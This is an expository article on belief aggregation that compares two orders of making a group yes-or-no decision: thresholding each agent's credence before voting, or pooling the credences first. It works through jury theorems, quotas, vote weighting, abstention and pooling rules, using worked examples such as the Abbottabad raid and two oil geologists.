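# Turning uncertain opinions into a yes-or-no group decision: threshold each agent first, or combine the beliefs first

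## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Belief aggregation combines the opinions of several agents into one opinion for the group. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists all study it, and the agents may be people, sensors or computer programs. In one version of the problem, the agents hold degrees of belief but the group must answer yes or no. The group can ask each agent for a yes or a no and count the answers, or it can combine the degrees of belief into a single number and decide based on that. The two procedures sometimes produce opposite decisions from the same opinions.

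President Obama faced a problem of this kind in spring 2011, when he had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where intelligence analysts thought Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates he heard. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95 per cent, and the deputy director of intelligence, Michael Morell, put it at 60. Most people said about 80, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion offered "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50/50. The plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is about 69. The raid found bin Laden there, but a single outcome cannot show whether 50 or 69 was the better number to act on.

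### Degrees of belief and log-odds

A degree of belief, or graded opinion, is a probability between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly an agent believes a statement. Philosophers usually call it a credence. Morell's 60 per cent described his own confidence, since bin Laden either lived in the compound or did not. Such a number can still be definite, and Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a standard test for finding it. A person chooses between two bets with the same prize. One wins if a certain foreign leader falls from power by the end of the year, and the other wins if a marble drawn at random from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. Someone who prefers the urn believes that the leader's fall is at most 30 per cent likely. The experimenter then changes the mix of marbles until the person no longer cares which bet to take, and the share of red marbles at that point is the person's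 degree of belief.

Odds put the same opinion on another scale. If p is the probability of a statement, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4, or four to one on. The log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at p = 0.5 and symmetric around it. With natural logarithms:

| Probability p | Odds p/(1 − p) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
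| 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, a given step in probability is larger near certainty. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about four times as much evidence as moving from 0.5 to 0.6, although the step in probability is less than half as large.

Log-odds measure evidence because of Bayes' theorem. Turing calls the theorem the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper long kept secret. The odds of a theory after new data equal the odds before, multiplied by a factor, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true divided by their probability if it is false. In Turing's example, which uses invented figures, a man may have died of heart failure. Heart failure kills one man in five, so the starting odds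 are 1/4. The man died in bed, as do two thirds of heart-failure victims and a quarter of men who die of other causes, which gives a factor of 8/3. His father died of heart failure (factor 2.4) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (factor 10). Multiplying the starting odds by the three factors gives odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so Turing's codebreakers could add scores. The sum is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not.

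Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5 per cent chance that one state will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent; the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. Their combined estimate should be above 40 per cent, since each analyst would have gone higher on seeing the other's evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their effects can be added in log-odds. The starting point is −2.94, the imports add 2.10 and the exercises add 2.54, which comes to 1.69, or a probability of 0.84. This addition would not be justified if both analysts had read the same file and judged it differently. The Abbottabad debate seems closer to that second situation, because Morell remarked that everyone was looking at the same material and that the differences came from past experience.

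### Calibration, and how much evidence stands behind a number

An agent is calibrated if its stated degrees of belief match how often things happen. The standard definition comes from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates it for a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if, for every number t, it rains on about a share t of the days when the forecast is t. A weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

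A calibrated forecaster can be uninformative. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every morning is calibrated by Dawid's definition but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) makes the same point about computer classifiers. Among the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at p, a share p are positive, but the true probabilities of individual cases may differ widely from p.

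A single probability also hides how much evidence stands behind it. An agent may say 0.5 after seeing a great deal of evenly balanced evidence, or after seeing none. Subjective logic, a formalism that Audun Jøsang developed, keeps the two apart. As Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, defines it, an opinion on a statement has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three sum to 1. The base rate is the probability that the agent would assign before seeing any evidence. To get back to one number, the agent shares out the uncertainty according to the base rate:

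projected probability = b + a·u

Jøsang's worked opinion has b = 0.7, d = 0.1, u = 0.2 and a = 0.5, which gives a projected probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The same opinion results from drawing eight balls from an urn with unknown contents and getting seven red and one black. With r observations for a statement and s against it, b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2), so seven and one give exactly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. As observations accumulate, u shrinks towards zero.

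*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) lists the special cases of an opinion: b = 1 means "true", d = 1 means "false", b + d = 1 is an ordinary probability, and b + d = 0 is an opinion with no evidence behind it. The base rate is often 0.5 for yes-or-no questions, according to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which applies such opinions to structured arguments that a system is safe. For a rare disease, a much lower base rate would make more sense.

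The uncertainty term is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser want intelligence analysts to report as confidence, namely how far an estimate might move when new information arrives. With the base rate at 0.5, an observer who has drawn no balls estimates 0.5 and moves to 0.67 after one red ball. An observer who has drawn 500 red and 500 black balls also estimates 0.5, but one more red ball barely changes that estimate.

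### Where the threshold comes from

To act on a probability, an agent needs a threshold: the degree of belief above which the answer is yes. Its value follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let F be the cost of a false yes (raiding a house where bin Laden does not live) and M the cost of a false no (leaving him there), and let right answers cost nothing. An agent with degree of belief p who says yes is wrong with probability 1 − p and expects to pay (1 − p)F. Saying no has an expected cost of pM. Yes is the cheaper answer when (1 − p)F is less than pM, and solving for p gives

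say yes when p > F/(F + M)

If a false yes and a false no are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false yes is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. An agent at 0.85 then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for a yes and 0.85 for a no, so it should say no even though it thinks the statement is very probably true. At 0.95 the expected losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so it should say yes. On the log-odds scale, the threshold is the natural logarithm of F/M, the ratio of the loss from a false yes to the loss from a false no, which is 2.20 here.

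Right answers can have costs too, as when a correct diagnosis leads to an expensive treatment. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives the general rule for detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder that can lead to strokes. The formula has the same form, but F becomes the extra cost of a false yes over a correct no, and M the extra cost of a false no over a correct yes. The paper's threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent, because missing the disorder becomes more costly even though the reading of the heart trace stays the same.

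Doctors reason this way without formulas. They may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*). The formal version in medicine goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, whose model finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good (*The threshold model revisited*).

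Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against mixing the probability, which should depend on the evidence, with the threshold, which depends on the consequences of the decision. An analyst who lowers a probability from 0.7 to 0.5 because they dislike the thought of a failed raid has included the cost of failure in the probability. If the president also applies a cautious threshold, that cost is counted twice.

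The rule also depends on calibration. In a medical screening example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. One group of patients has a true probability of 0.40, so the right answer for them is yes. An overconfident model that triples the log-odds turns 0.40 into 0.23, and the decision becomes no.

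Some yes-or-no decisions also allow "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes test instructions under which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only for someone more than 90 per cent sure. On a yes-or-no question, the best policy is then to say yes when the probability of yes is above 0.9, no when it is below 0.1, and "I don't know" in between.

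### Two orders of the same two operations

To turn several graded opinions into one answer, a group must discretise and aggregate. Discretising means replacing a graded opinion with yes or no (or, in some variants, "no answer"), and aggregating means going from many opinions to one. In the threshold-first procedure, each agent discretises its own opinion, and the group then counts the answers against a quota, the number or share of yes votes required for a group yes. In the combine-first procedure, the group merges the graded opinions into one group opinion and then discretises it. Raumer, Fuchs and Groh (2014) faced this choice in *Reaching Consensus Among Mobile Agents* when they designed software that lets mobile devices agree on whether their owners are taking part in the same conversation. Each device holds a subjective-logic opinion on the matter, and either the devices or the group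 can discretise.

Suppose the four agents in the Abbottabad example decide by majority vote under threshold-first, and by the plain average of their probabilities, 0.69, under combine-first. If a false yes and a false no are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Three of the four agents say yes and the average also passes, so both orders give yes. If a false yes is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Only the team leader says yes and the average is well below the threshold, so both orders give no. But if a false yes is twice as bad, the threshold is 0.67. The vote splits two against two, so threshold-first gives no, while the average is just above the threshold, so combine-first gives yes. The group opinion also depends on how the beliefs are combined, since averaging the four log-odds instead of the probabilities gives 0.75.

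*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) represents each order as a chain of functions. In one, each agent's belief becomes a vote, and a voting rule picks the answer. In the other, a merging function combines the beliefs into a group belief, and a final function converts that into a yes-or-no answer. The merging function is a betting market in which agents buy contracts that pay out if the statement is true, and the price at which the market settles serves as the group's belief.

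Wang (2022), in *Aggregating Credences into a Belief*, places the problem on a wider map by asking whether the individual opinions are graded or binary, and whether the group's opinion is graded or binary:

| | Graded group opinion | Yes-or-no group opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Graded individual opinions | Probabilistic opinion pooling | Heterogeneous belief aggregation |
| Yes-or-no individual opinions | Rarely studied | Judgement aggregation |

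The question here belongs in the top right cell, which Wang's later article *Aggregating individual credences into collective binary beliefs* renames "binarizing belief aggregation". Threshold-first rules turn each agent's probability into a yes or no and then combine the answers, as in the bottom right cell. Combine-first rules merge the probabilities, as in the top left cell, and then apply a threshold. Wang also allows direct rules, which go from the individual probabilities to a group yes or no without either intermediate step. The cells don't cover every case, because an agent who answers on a five-step scale fits neither row.

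A group may want graded inputs because they carry more information, and a binary output for practical reasons. A jury must return "guilty" or "not guilty", but a scientific panel that advises policymakers may do better to report probabilities, and the government can then announce a plain position. Wang notes that philosophers have their own version of the threshold rule, the Lockean thesis, under which an agent should believe a statement exactly when its probability exceeds some threshold. The thesis does not specify where the threshold comes from.

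### What can count as a good procedure

When a question has a correct answer, an obvious way to judge a procedure is by its accuracy, which Airiau and colleagues define as the probability that it returns the correct answer, given the true state of the world. Accuracy alone can mislead when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a false yes is nine times as bad as a false no, a procedure that makes ten false noes in a hundred cases has a total loss of 10, while one that makes only two false yeses has a total loss of 18.

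Fairness is a different standard from truth. Its usual minimum requirement is anonymity, which means that the group's answer stays the same if the agents swap opinions among themselves (Wang and Kim 2023, *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*). The two standards can conflict. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest Abbottabad estimate because it came from a "Red Team" with orders to question the evidence. This is sensible for accuracy but violates anonymity. Wang suggests that groups usually put truth and consistency first when they pool beliefs about the world, and fairness first when they pool preferences or moral judgements.

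A procedure should also work well when agents care about the outcome. An official who wants a raid can report a belief of 0.99 when it is really 0.7, or vote yes when it is 0.4, and procedures differ in how much such misreporting can change the group's decision.

When a group decides several connected questions, its answers can contradict one another. Wang gives the example of a political party that asks experts whether artificial intelligence will outperform humans in all areas by 2050, whether it will replace them in the labour market if it does, and whether it will replace them. A party that answers yes, yes and no has contradicted itself, even if every expert was coherent. Consistency forbids such contradictions. Deductive closure requires the group to accept every statement under discussion that follows from those it has accepted. Wang and Kim prove that rules which settle each statement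 separately can rarely meet these two requirements.

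## Threshold-first: each agent decides, then votes are counted

In threshold-first, the group sees only its members' votes, not their opinions. The result depends on the personal threshold at which each agent votes yes and the quota of yes votes the group requires.

### Personal thresholds and quotas

Suppose five agents hold the opinions 0.35, 0.55, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.91. If they all use a threshold of 0.5, four vote yes, but at a threshold of 0.7 only two do. With a quota of three, the group's answer changes from yes to no although nobody's opinion has changed. Lowering the quota to two would change the answer back to yes.

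The threshold and the quota can offset each other, but they affect the decision differently. One group might use a threshold of 0.9 and a quota of one, so that a single near-certain agent is enough for a yes. Another might use a threshold of 0.5 and require unanimity, so that a single doubter can block a yes. If one agent is at 0.95 and four are at 0.3, the first group answers yes and the second no. If all five are at 0.6, the first answers no and the second yes.

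Agents in the same group may also differ in how much they demand before saying yes. A sceptical agent has a high threshold and a credulous one a low threshold. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, use a model from signal detection theory that makes the effect easy to calculate. Each agent gets one noisy measurement from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 1 if the statement is true and on 0 if it is false. If both are equally likely at the start, a measurement x gives log-odds of x − 0.5, and the personal threshold fixes how often the agent votes yes:

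| Personal threshold | Votes yes if the statement is true | Votes yes if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (credulous) | 97% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.8 (sceptical) | 19% | 3% |

All these agents have equally good evidence and would draw the same degree of belief from the same evidence. Yet the majority of a large group of sceptics will almost always vote no, and the majority of a large group of credulous agents will almost always vote yes, whether or not the statement is true. The share of yes votes is still informative. If 19 per cent of a large group of sceptics vote yes, the statement is almost certainly true, since only about 3 per cent would do so if it were false.

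### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for counting votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Every agent votes, and the number of agents is odd, so there are no ties. Each agent is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake does not make another's more likely. If p is above one half, larger groups are right more often, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

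If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. Adding these gives the probability that the majority is right, 83.7 per cent. With eleven such agents, it rises to 92 per cent. A larger group can also make up for less accurate agents. If 101 agents are each right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right in about 84 per cent of cases, roughly the same as with the five better agents.

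Adding two agents to a group shows why accuracy improves. They can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote. Two right votes then turn a wrong majority into a right one, and two wrong votes do the reverse. The probabilities of these two events are in the ratio (1 − p)p² to p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p to 1 − p. So the newcomers correct a wrong result more often than they overturn a right one exactly when p is above one half.

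By the same argument, majority voting makes a group less accurate than its members when each is right less than half the time. Five agents who are each right 40 per cent of the time have a correct majority only 32 per cent of the time, and adding more of them pushes the figure towards zero. If somebody knows how inaccurate the members are, such a group would do better to follow one member picked at random, and better still to do the opposite of what its majority recommends.

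Agents need not be equally reliable. A 1989 generalisation by Owen and colleagues requires only that their average reliability exceed one half (Karge 2026, *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*). Independence is harder to do without, because agents who learned from the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a simple majority is the wrong quota

Condorcet's theorem uses a single probability p that an agent votes correctly, whether the statement is true or false. A real agent has two rates: the probability h of a yes vote when the statement is true (the hit rate), and the probability g of a yes vote when it is false (the false-alarm rate). The theorem applies directly only if the agent is equally accurate in both cases, so that h = 1 − g.

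In a large group of independent agents, the share of yes votes settles near h if the statement is true and near g if it is false. A quota between the two tells the situations apart, and a quota outside that range does not. Marshall and colleagues state this as the condition for a group to improve on both of its members' error rates at once:

g < quota < h

A simple majority satisfies it only if h is above one half and g is below.

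Max Wolf and colleagues published this idea in 2013 in a model of animals that watch for predators. According to *Bigger groups make better decisions* (Olson, 2013), each member first votes in secret on whether a predator is present. The members then pool their votes and vote again, this time voting yes only if a large enough share of the first votes were yes. A single member detects 60 per cent of predators and raises a false alarm 30 per cent of the time when there is none. With a quota of 45 per cent, a group of 65 such members detects about 99 per cent of predators and raises a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time when there is none. With a quota of two thirds, which is above a single member's hit rate, the same group would detect only about 13 per cent of predators.

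Wolf's team also measured the quotas that human groups used in an experiment. Each quota fell between the group's own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Olson concludes that humans are adapted to use intermediate quorums. The experiment supports this only loosely, because many quotas lie between the two rates, and a habit of following roughly half the group would often produce one of them.

Marshall and colleagues also modelled where the two rates come from. In their model, each member sets its personal threshold to suit the prior probability of the statement and the costs of the two errors, as a rational individual should. They then simulated groups with different quotas. The table shows three of their settings and the voting rates each implies. The last column gives the quota at which accuracy approached 100 per cent as the group grew.

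| Prior probability | Cost of a false yes (false no = 1) | Hit rate / false-alarm rate | Accuracy of one member | Large group, simple majority | Quota that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 91% / 62% | 85% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 91% / 64% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 17% / 3% | 41% | 30% | 3.5% |

In the first two settings, most members vote yes even when the statement is false, so a large group voting by majority always answers yes and is right only as often as the statement is true. In the second setting, this makes the large group worse than a single member, although each member is right 75 per cent of the time and Condorcet's theorem, applied to that average, would predict a nearly perfect group. Members in the third setting are right less than half the time because they avoid saying yes when a false yes is ten times as bad as a false no. Their votes are still informative,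 and the group can use them by setting a low quota for yes.

People usually demand a larger majority when a false yes is the worse error, so a quota of 3.5 per cent looks backwards. Whether a low or a high quota is right depends on whether the members have already allowed for that harm in their votes, as Bayes' theorem shows. If all members have the same two rates, h and g, each yes vote adds ln(h/g) to the log-odds that the statement is true, and each no vote adds ln((1 − h)/(1 − g)), which is negative. The group should answer yes when the prior log-odds plus all these terms exceed the log-odds threshold, ln(F/M).

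Suppose ten members have Wolf's rates of 60 and 30 per cent, and the prior is one half. Each yes adds 0.69 to the log-odds and each no subtracts 0.56. If the two errors are equally bad, five yes votes are enough. If a false yes is nine times as bad and the members vote as before, the total must exceed 2.20, so the quota rises to seven. A more harmful false yes therefore justifies a higher quota when the members don't allow for that harm in their own votes. But if they do, as in the third row of the table, each yes adds 1.90 and each no subtracts only 0.16, so two yes votes out of ten are enough. If a group raises both the personal thresholds and the quota without checking how the members now vote, it will allow for the same harm twice.

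The relative harm of the two errors affects the best quota less as the group grows. Among 65 members with Wolf's rates, the best quota rises only from 30 votes to 31 when a false yes becomes nine times as bad, because the votes supply so much evidence. Marshall and colleagues credit Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) with the first general solution for groups of a fixed size, and they conclude that majority voting is usually suboptimal. By "usually" they mean across most of a chart of prior probabilities and relative harms, where lopsided cases take up most of the space. How often the majority is the wrong quota in practice depends on how lopsided real decisions are.

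### Weighting votes by the voter's record

The same reasoning applies when agents differ in ability. Suppose agent i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true, the errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A yes vote from this agent is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as probable if the statement is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by that factor. A no vote divides the odds by it. In logarithms, every vote adds or subtracts

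wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and the group should answer yes if the total is positive. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman treated it in 1984. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that it is the same thing as the "naive Bayes" classifier of machine learning. No other way of using the votes makes fewer errors on average, as long as the assumptions hold.

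An agent who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. In a committee with one 90 per cent agent and four 60 per cent agents, the weaker agents have a combined weight of only 1.62, so the expert always decides and the committee is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority of the same five agents is right 79 per cent of the time. Three agents at 70 per cent, with weights of 0.85 each, could outvote the expert if they agreed. An agent at 50 per cent gets no weight, and an agent who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the group should count that agent's yes as a no.

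An agent's yes and no votes should have different weights when its hit rate differs from its accuracy on false statements. A yes vote from the sceptical agent with a threshold of 0.8 adds 1.85 to the log-odds, but a no vote subtracts only 0.18. These weights are reversed for the credulous agent.

In *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, Marshall, Brown and Radford expect weighting to help most in small groups whose members are fairly inaccurate on average but differ widely in accuracy. In large or highly accurate groups, the plain majority is already close to perfect. They also note that weights proportional to accuracy would still improve on equal votes, and that the logarithmic rule has improved diagnoses when researchers applied it to groups of clinicians assembled after the fact.

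The weights depend on the agents' accuracies, which in practice can only be estimated from track records. An agent that has been right in three cases out of three has an observed accuracy of 100 per cent, so its weight is infinite and it would overrule everybody else. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule for turning records into weights is best for all possible true accuracies. For short records, they propose the observed accuracy minus one half as the weight, which would be 0.5 here. A Bayesian who starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely would instead estimate the agent's accuracy as (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 and use a weight of 1.39. Jøsang's urn formula also gives 0.8 for three red balls out of three.

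Here, unlike in a graded opinion, the log-odds depend on how often the agent has been right, so an agent's vote has the same weight in every case. A doctor with a 90 per cent record gets a weight of 2.20 whether she considers the diagnosis obvious or a coin toss. Her confidence about the particular patient is lost when she rounds it to a yes or a no. Marshall, Brown and Radford call the weight "subjective confidence", which can be confusing because their formula uses the agent's overall accuracy.

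### Abstention as a third answer

Letting agents abstain recovers part of that information. In the committee of one expert and four weaker agents, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time if the four abstain, compared with 79 per cent if everyone votes. A group that allows abstention has to decide whether its quota is a share of the votes cast or of all members. If four of ten members vote yes, one votes no and five abstain, yes has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members.

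McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, works out who should abstain when nobody knows how well informed the others are. Citizens choose by majority vote between two policies, each equally likely to be the better one. All want the better policy, and voting costs nothing. Each citizen has a private opinion that is right with probability q, which varies from one half to 1 across citizens. They know their own q and the overall distribution of q, and their opinions are independent given which policy is better.

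Even a citizen with a real but weak opinion may do better to abstain. One vote matters only if the others are tied or one vote apart. Since the others are right more often than wrong, the better policy is more likely to lead by one vote than to trail by one. A vote for the worse policy is therefore more likely to change the result than a vote for the better one. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. A citizen should vote only if q is high enough to outweigh this effect, so there is a threshold T below which the citizen abstains.

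In a large electorate, T settles where

average q of those who vote = T²/(T² + (1 − T)²)

If q is spread evenly between one half and 1, T is about 0.71. About 59 per cent of citizens vote, and 85 per cent of the votes go to the better policy. Because both policies start out equally likely to be the better one, q is also the strength of the citizen's graded opinion on this question. A citizen therefore votes yes if their graded opinion is above 0.71, votes no if it is below 0.29, and abstains in between.

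The formula means that the citizen at the threshold has half the log-odds of an average vote. Ideal weights would be proportional to each citizen's log-odds, but an ordinary ballot allows only no weight or full weight. The abstention rule rounds each citizen's ideal weight to whichever is closer.

McMurray proves that the probability of choosing the better policy is highest when citizens abstain in this way. Forcing everyone to vote lowers it, and so does discouraging moderately informed people who would choose to vote. The size of the benefit depends on how fast the chance of error shrinks in large electorates. With q spread evenly, 1,000 citizens who may abstain are about as reliable as 1,280 who must all vote, or about 800 whose votes are ideally weighted. Allowing abstention thus recovers roughly half of what is lost by making everyone vote with equal weight.

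These results depend on citizens knowing how well informed they are. McMurray notes that more people vote if they overrate their own expertise. The model also requires citizens to share goals, though not perfectly. When only a fixed majority wants the policy that suits the circumstances, some citizens still abstain, but fewer than when everyone wants it.

Karge's jury theorem has agents learn their own reliability instead of assuming they know it. Each agent has a fixed but unknown probability of being right on a random task. It answers a series of practice tasks and updates its estimate of that probability each time it finds out whether it was right. Before the final task, it calculates the probability that its reliability exceeds one half, and it votes only if that probability is above a set level, the gate. An agent that starts with no view and gets three practice answers right and two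 wrong calculates a probability of about 0.65, so it votes if the gate is 0.5 and abstains if the gate is 0.75.

Karge assumes that tasks are independent draws from one source, that agents err independently and that they do not improve with practice. The theorem also requires the average reliability of all agents to exceed one half by some margin, and the gate to leave every competent agent a minimum chance of voting. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Owen and colleagues showed in 1989 that the reliability condition already guarantees this when everybody votes, so the benefit of the gate is in finite groups.

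Letting only agents who did well on practice tasks vote can make a correct majority much more likely. Karge simulated groups in which half the agents were right 35 per cent of the time and half 75 per cent, and each agent had 19 practice tasks. With the gate at 0.5, an agent votes if it got at least ten of them right, so about 99 per cent of the better agents pass and about 9 per cent of the weaker ones. For fifty agents, this raises the probability of a correct majority from about 73 per cent to about 99. The gated groups also did better than the ungated ones when Karge gave the agents misleading starting beliefs, with the good ones pessimistic and the bad ones optimistic. Very strict gates reversed the advantage because 19 tasks were too few for the better agents to pass, so they stopped voting too. The probability Karge proves is much lower than the simulated one, only about 17 per cent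 for the fifty agents.

Karge proposes using language models as the agents but leaves testing them to later work. In this theorem, "confidence" means an agent's general reliability, whereas McMurray's citizens know how good their information is on the question at hand. An agent that has done well in practice qualifies to vote under Karge's rule before it sees the final task, and it votes even if it can only guess the answer.

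## Combine-first: opinions are merged, then one threshold is applied

A vote doesn't show how sure the voter was about the case at hand. Combine-first keeps that information by merging the probabilities and making the yes-or-no decision at the end. But there are several reasonable ways to turn two probabilities into one, and they give different numbers.

Suppose two geologists must say whether there is oil under a field. Nora puts the probability at 0.4 and Piet puts it at 0.8, so their log-odds are −0.41 and 1.39.

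### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the agents' probabilities:

group probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Equal weights give 0.6, and a weight of three quarters for Piet gives 0.7. The formula fits cases where one of the agents has the chances right but nobody knows which. Each agent's weight is then the probability that this agent is right.

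With the linear pool, a group can merge opinions on a question without considering how its members divide it, because merging opinions on the separate parts and adding the results gives the same probability. Suppose the oil may lie in shallow or deep rock. Nora gives 0.36 to shallow oil and 0.04 to deep oil, while Piet gives 0.04 and 0.76. The linear pool gives 0.20 and 0.40, which add up to 0.60, the same as pooling their totals of 0.4 and 0.8 directly.

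Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review a theorem from the early 1980s. For questions with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pools make the group's probability of an event depend solely on the members' probabilities of that event and also adopt any set of opinions that all members share. With a linear pool, a committee can therefore take its questions one at a time, and nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions.

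The drawback is that an agent's weight must be the same for every event, or the group's probabilities may not add up. Piet can't have more weight on deep rock and less on shallow rock, even if deep rock is his speciality. Dietrich and List defend the linear pool as a fair procedure, but not as a good way to use the members' information. Still, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* reports that in practice it frequently beats more sophisticated methods, which often overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in past data. That is a reason to prefer a plain average when a group has few past cases from which to estimate anything better.

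### Averaging the log-odds

The logarithmic pool, also known as the geometric pool, averages the agents' log-odds and turns the result back into a probability:

group log-odds = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

With equal weights, Nora's and Piet's log-odds average 0.49, which is a probability of 0.62. That is close to the linear pool's 0.60, but the two rules diverge when someone is nearly certain. If Nora's probability were 0.001, the linear pool would give 0.40 and the logarithmic pool 0.06. An agent at exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, which makes the group's probability 0. If one agent is at exactly 0 and another at exactly 1, the formula is undefined, so Dietrich and List require every agent to give every outcome a probability above 0.

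With more than two outcomes, the group takes the geometric mean of the agents' probabilities for each outcome (for two agents, the square root of their product), then rescales the means to sum to 1. For shallow oil, deep oil and no oil, this gives 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54. The probability of oil is 0.46, down from the 0.62 the same rule gave when the only outcomes were oil and no oil. It falls because each geologist nearly rules out the layer where the other expects the oil, and a low probability from either one pulls the geometric mean down.

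### Adding the evidence

Both averages give a number between the agents' own. That is wrong if each agent has found separate evidence pointing the same way, since the group then knows more than any of its members. Multiplicative pooling allows for this. Suppose Nora and Piet started from the same prior probability, with log-odds L₀. Nora has since studied rock samples and Piet a seismic survey. Nora's evidence has moved her by L₁ − L₀ and Piet's has moved him by L₂ − L₀. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both where there is oil and where there is none, Bayes' theorem adds the two movements to the prior:

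group log-odds = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀) = L₁ + L₂ − L₀

For n agents, the group adds all the log-odds and subtracts the prior n − 1 times. This is the calculation that took Friedman and Zeckhauser's two analysts from 30 and 40 per cent to 84. With a prior of 0.5, L₀ is zero, and the formula in probabilities becomes

p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

which gives 0.32/0.44 = 0.73 for Nora and Piet. The same pair of numbers appears in Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, where a newspaper reader at 0.4 learns that a columnist is at 0.8. They favour multiplication over splitting the difference because the order in which opinions arrive should not matter. If the reader splits the difference with a columnist at 0.8 and then with another at 0.2, the result is 0.4. In the opposite order it is 0.55. Multiplication gives 0.4 in both orders.

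The group's probability should depend heavily on the prior. If oil was unlikely to begin with, at 0.2, both geologists have found evidence for it and the group should be at 0.91. If the prior was 0.9, both have found evidence against it and the group should be at 0.23, below either of them. Leaving out the prior can produce absurd results. For example, if two agents share a prior of 0.2 and have no evidence, multiplying their opinions gives 0.06. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, prove that multiplying the opinions without correcting for the prior is the same as multiplying the agents' priors and then updating on all the evidence. They think the uncorrected method can still be reasonable if one agent's prior reflects experience that the other lacks.

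### How each rule handles new evidence

A group may learn something new before or after it merges its opinions, and ideally the order would not affect the result. Suppose a drilling test gives a result three times as probable if there is oil as if there is none, which triples the odds of oil. The table compares three cases, with a prior of 0.5 for the multiplicative pool.

| Rule | Merge, then the group updates | Both update on the same test, then merge | Only Nora updates, then merge |
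|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.733 |
| Logarithmic | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.739 |
| Multiplicative | 0.889 | 0.960 | 0.889 |

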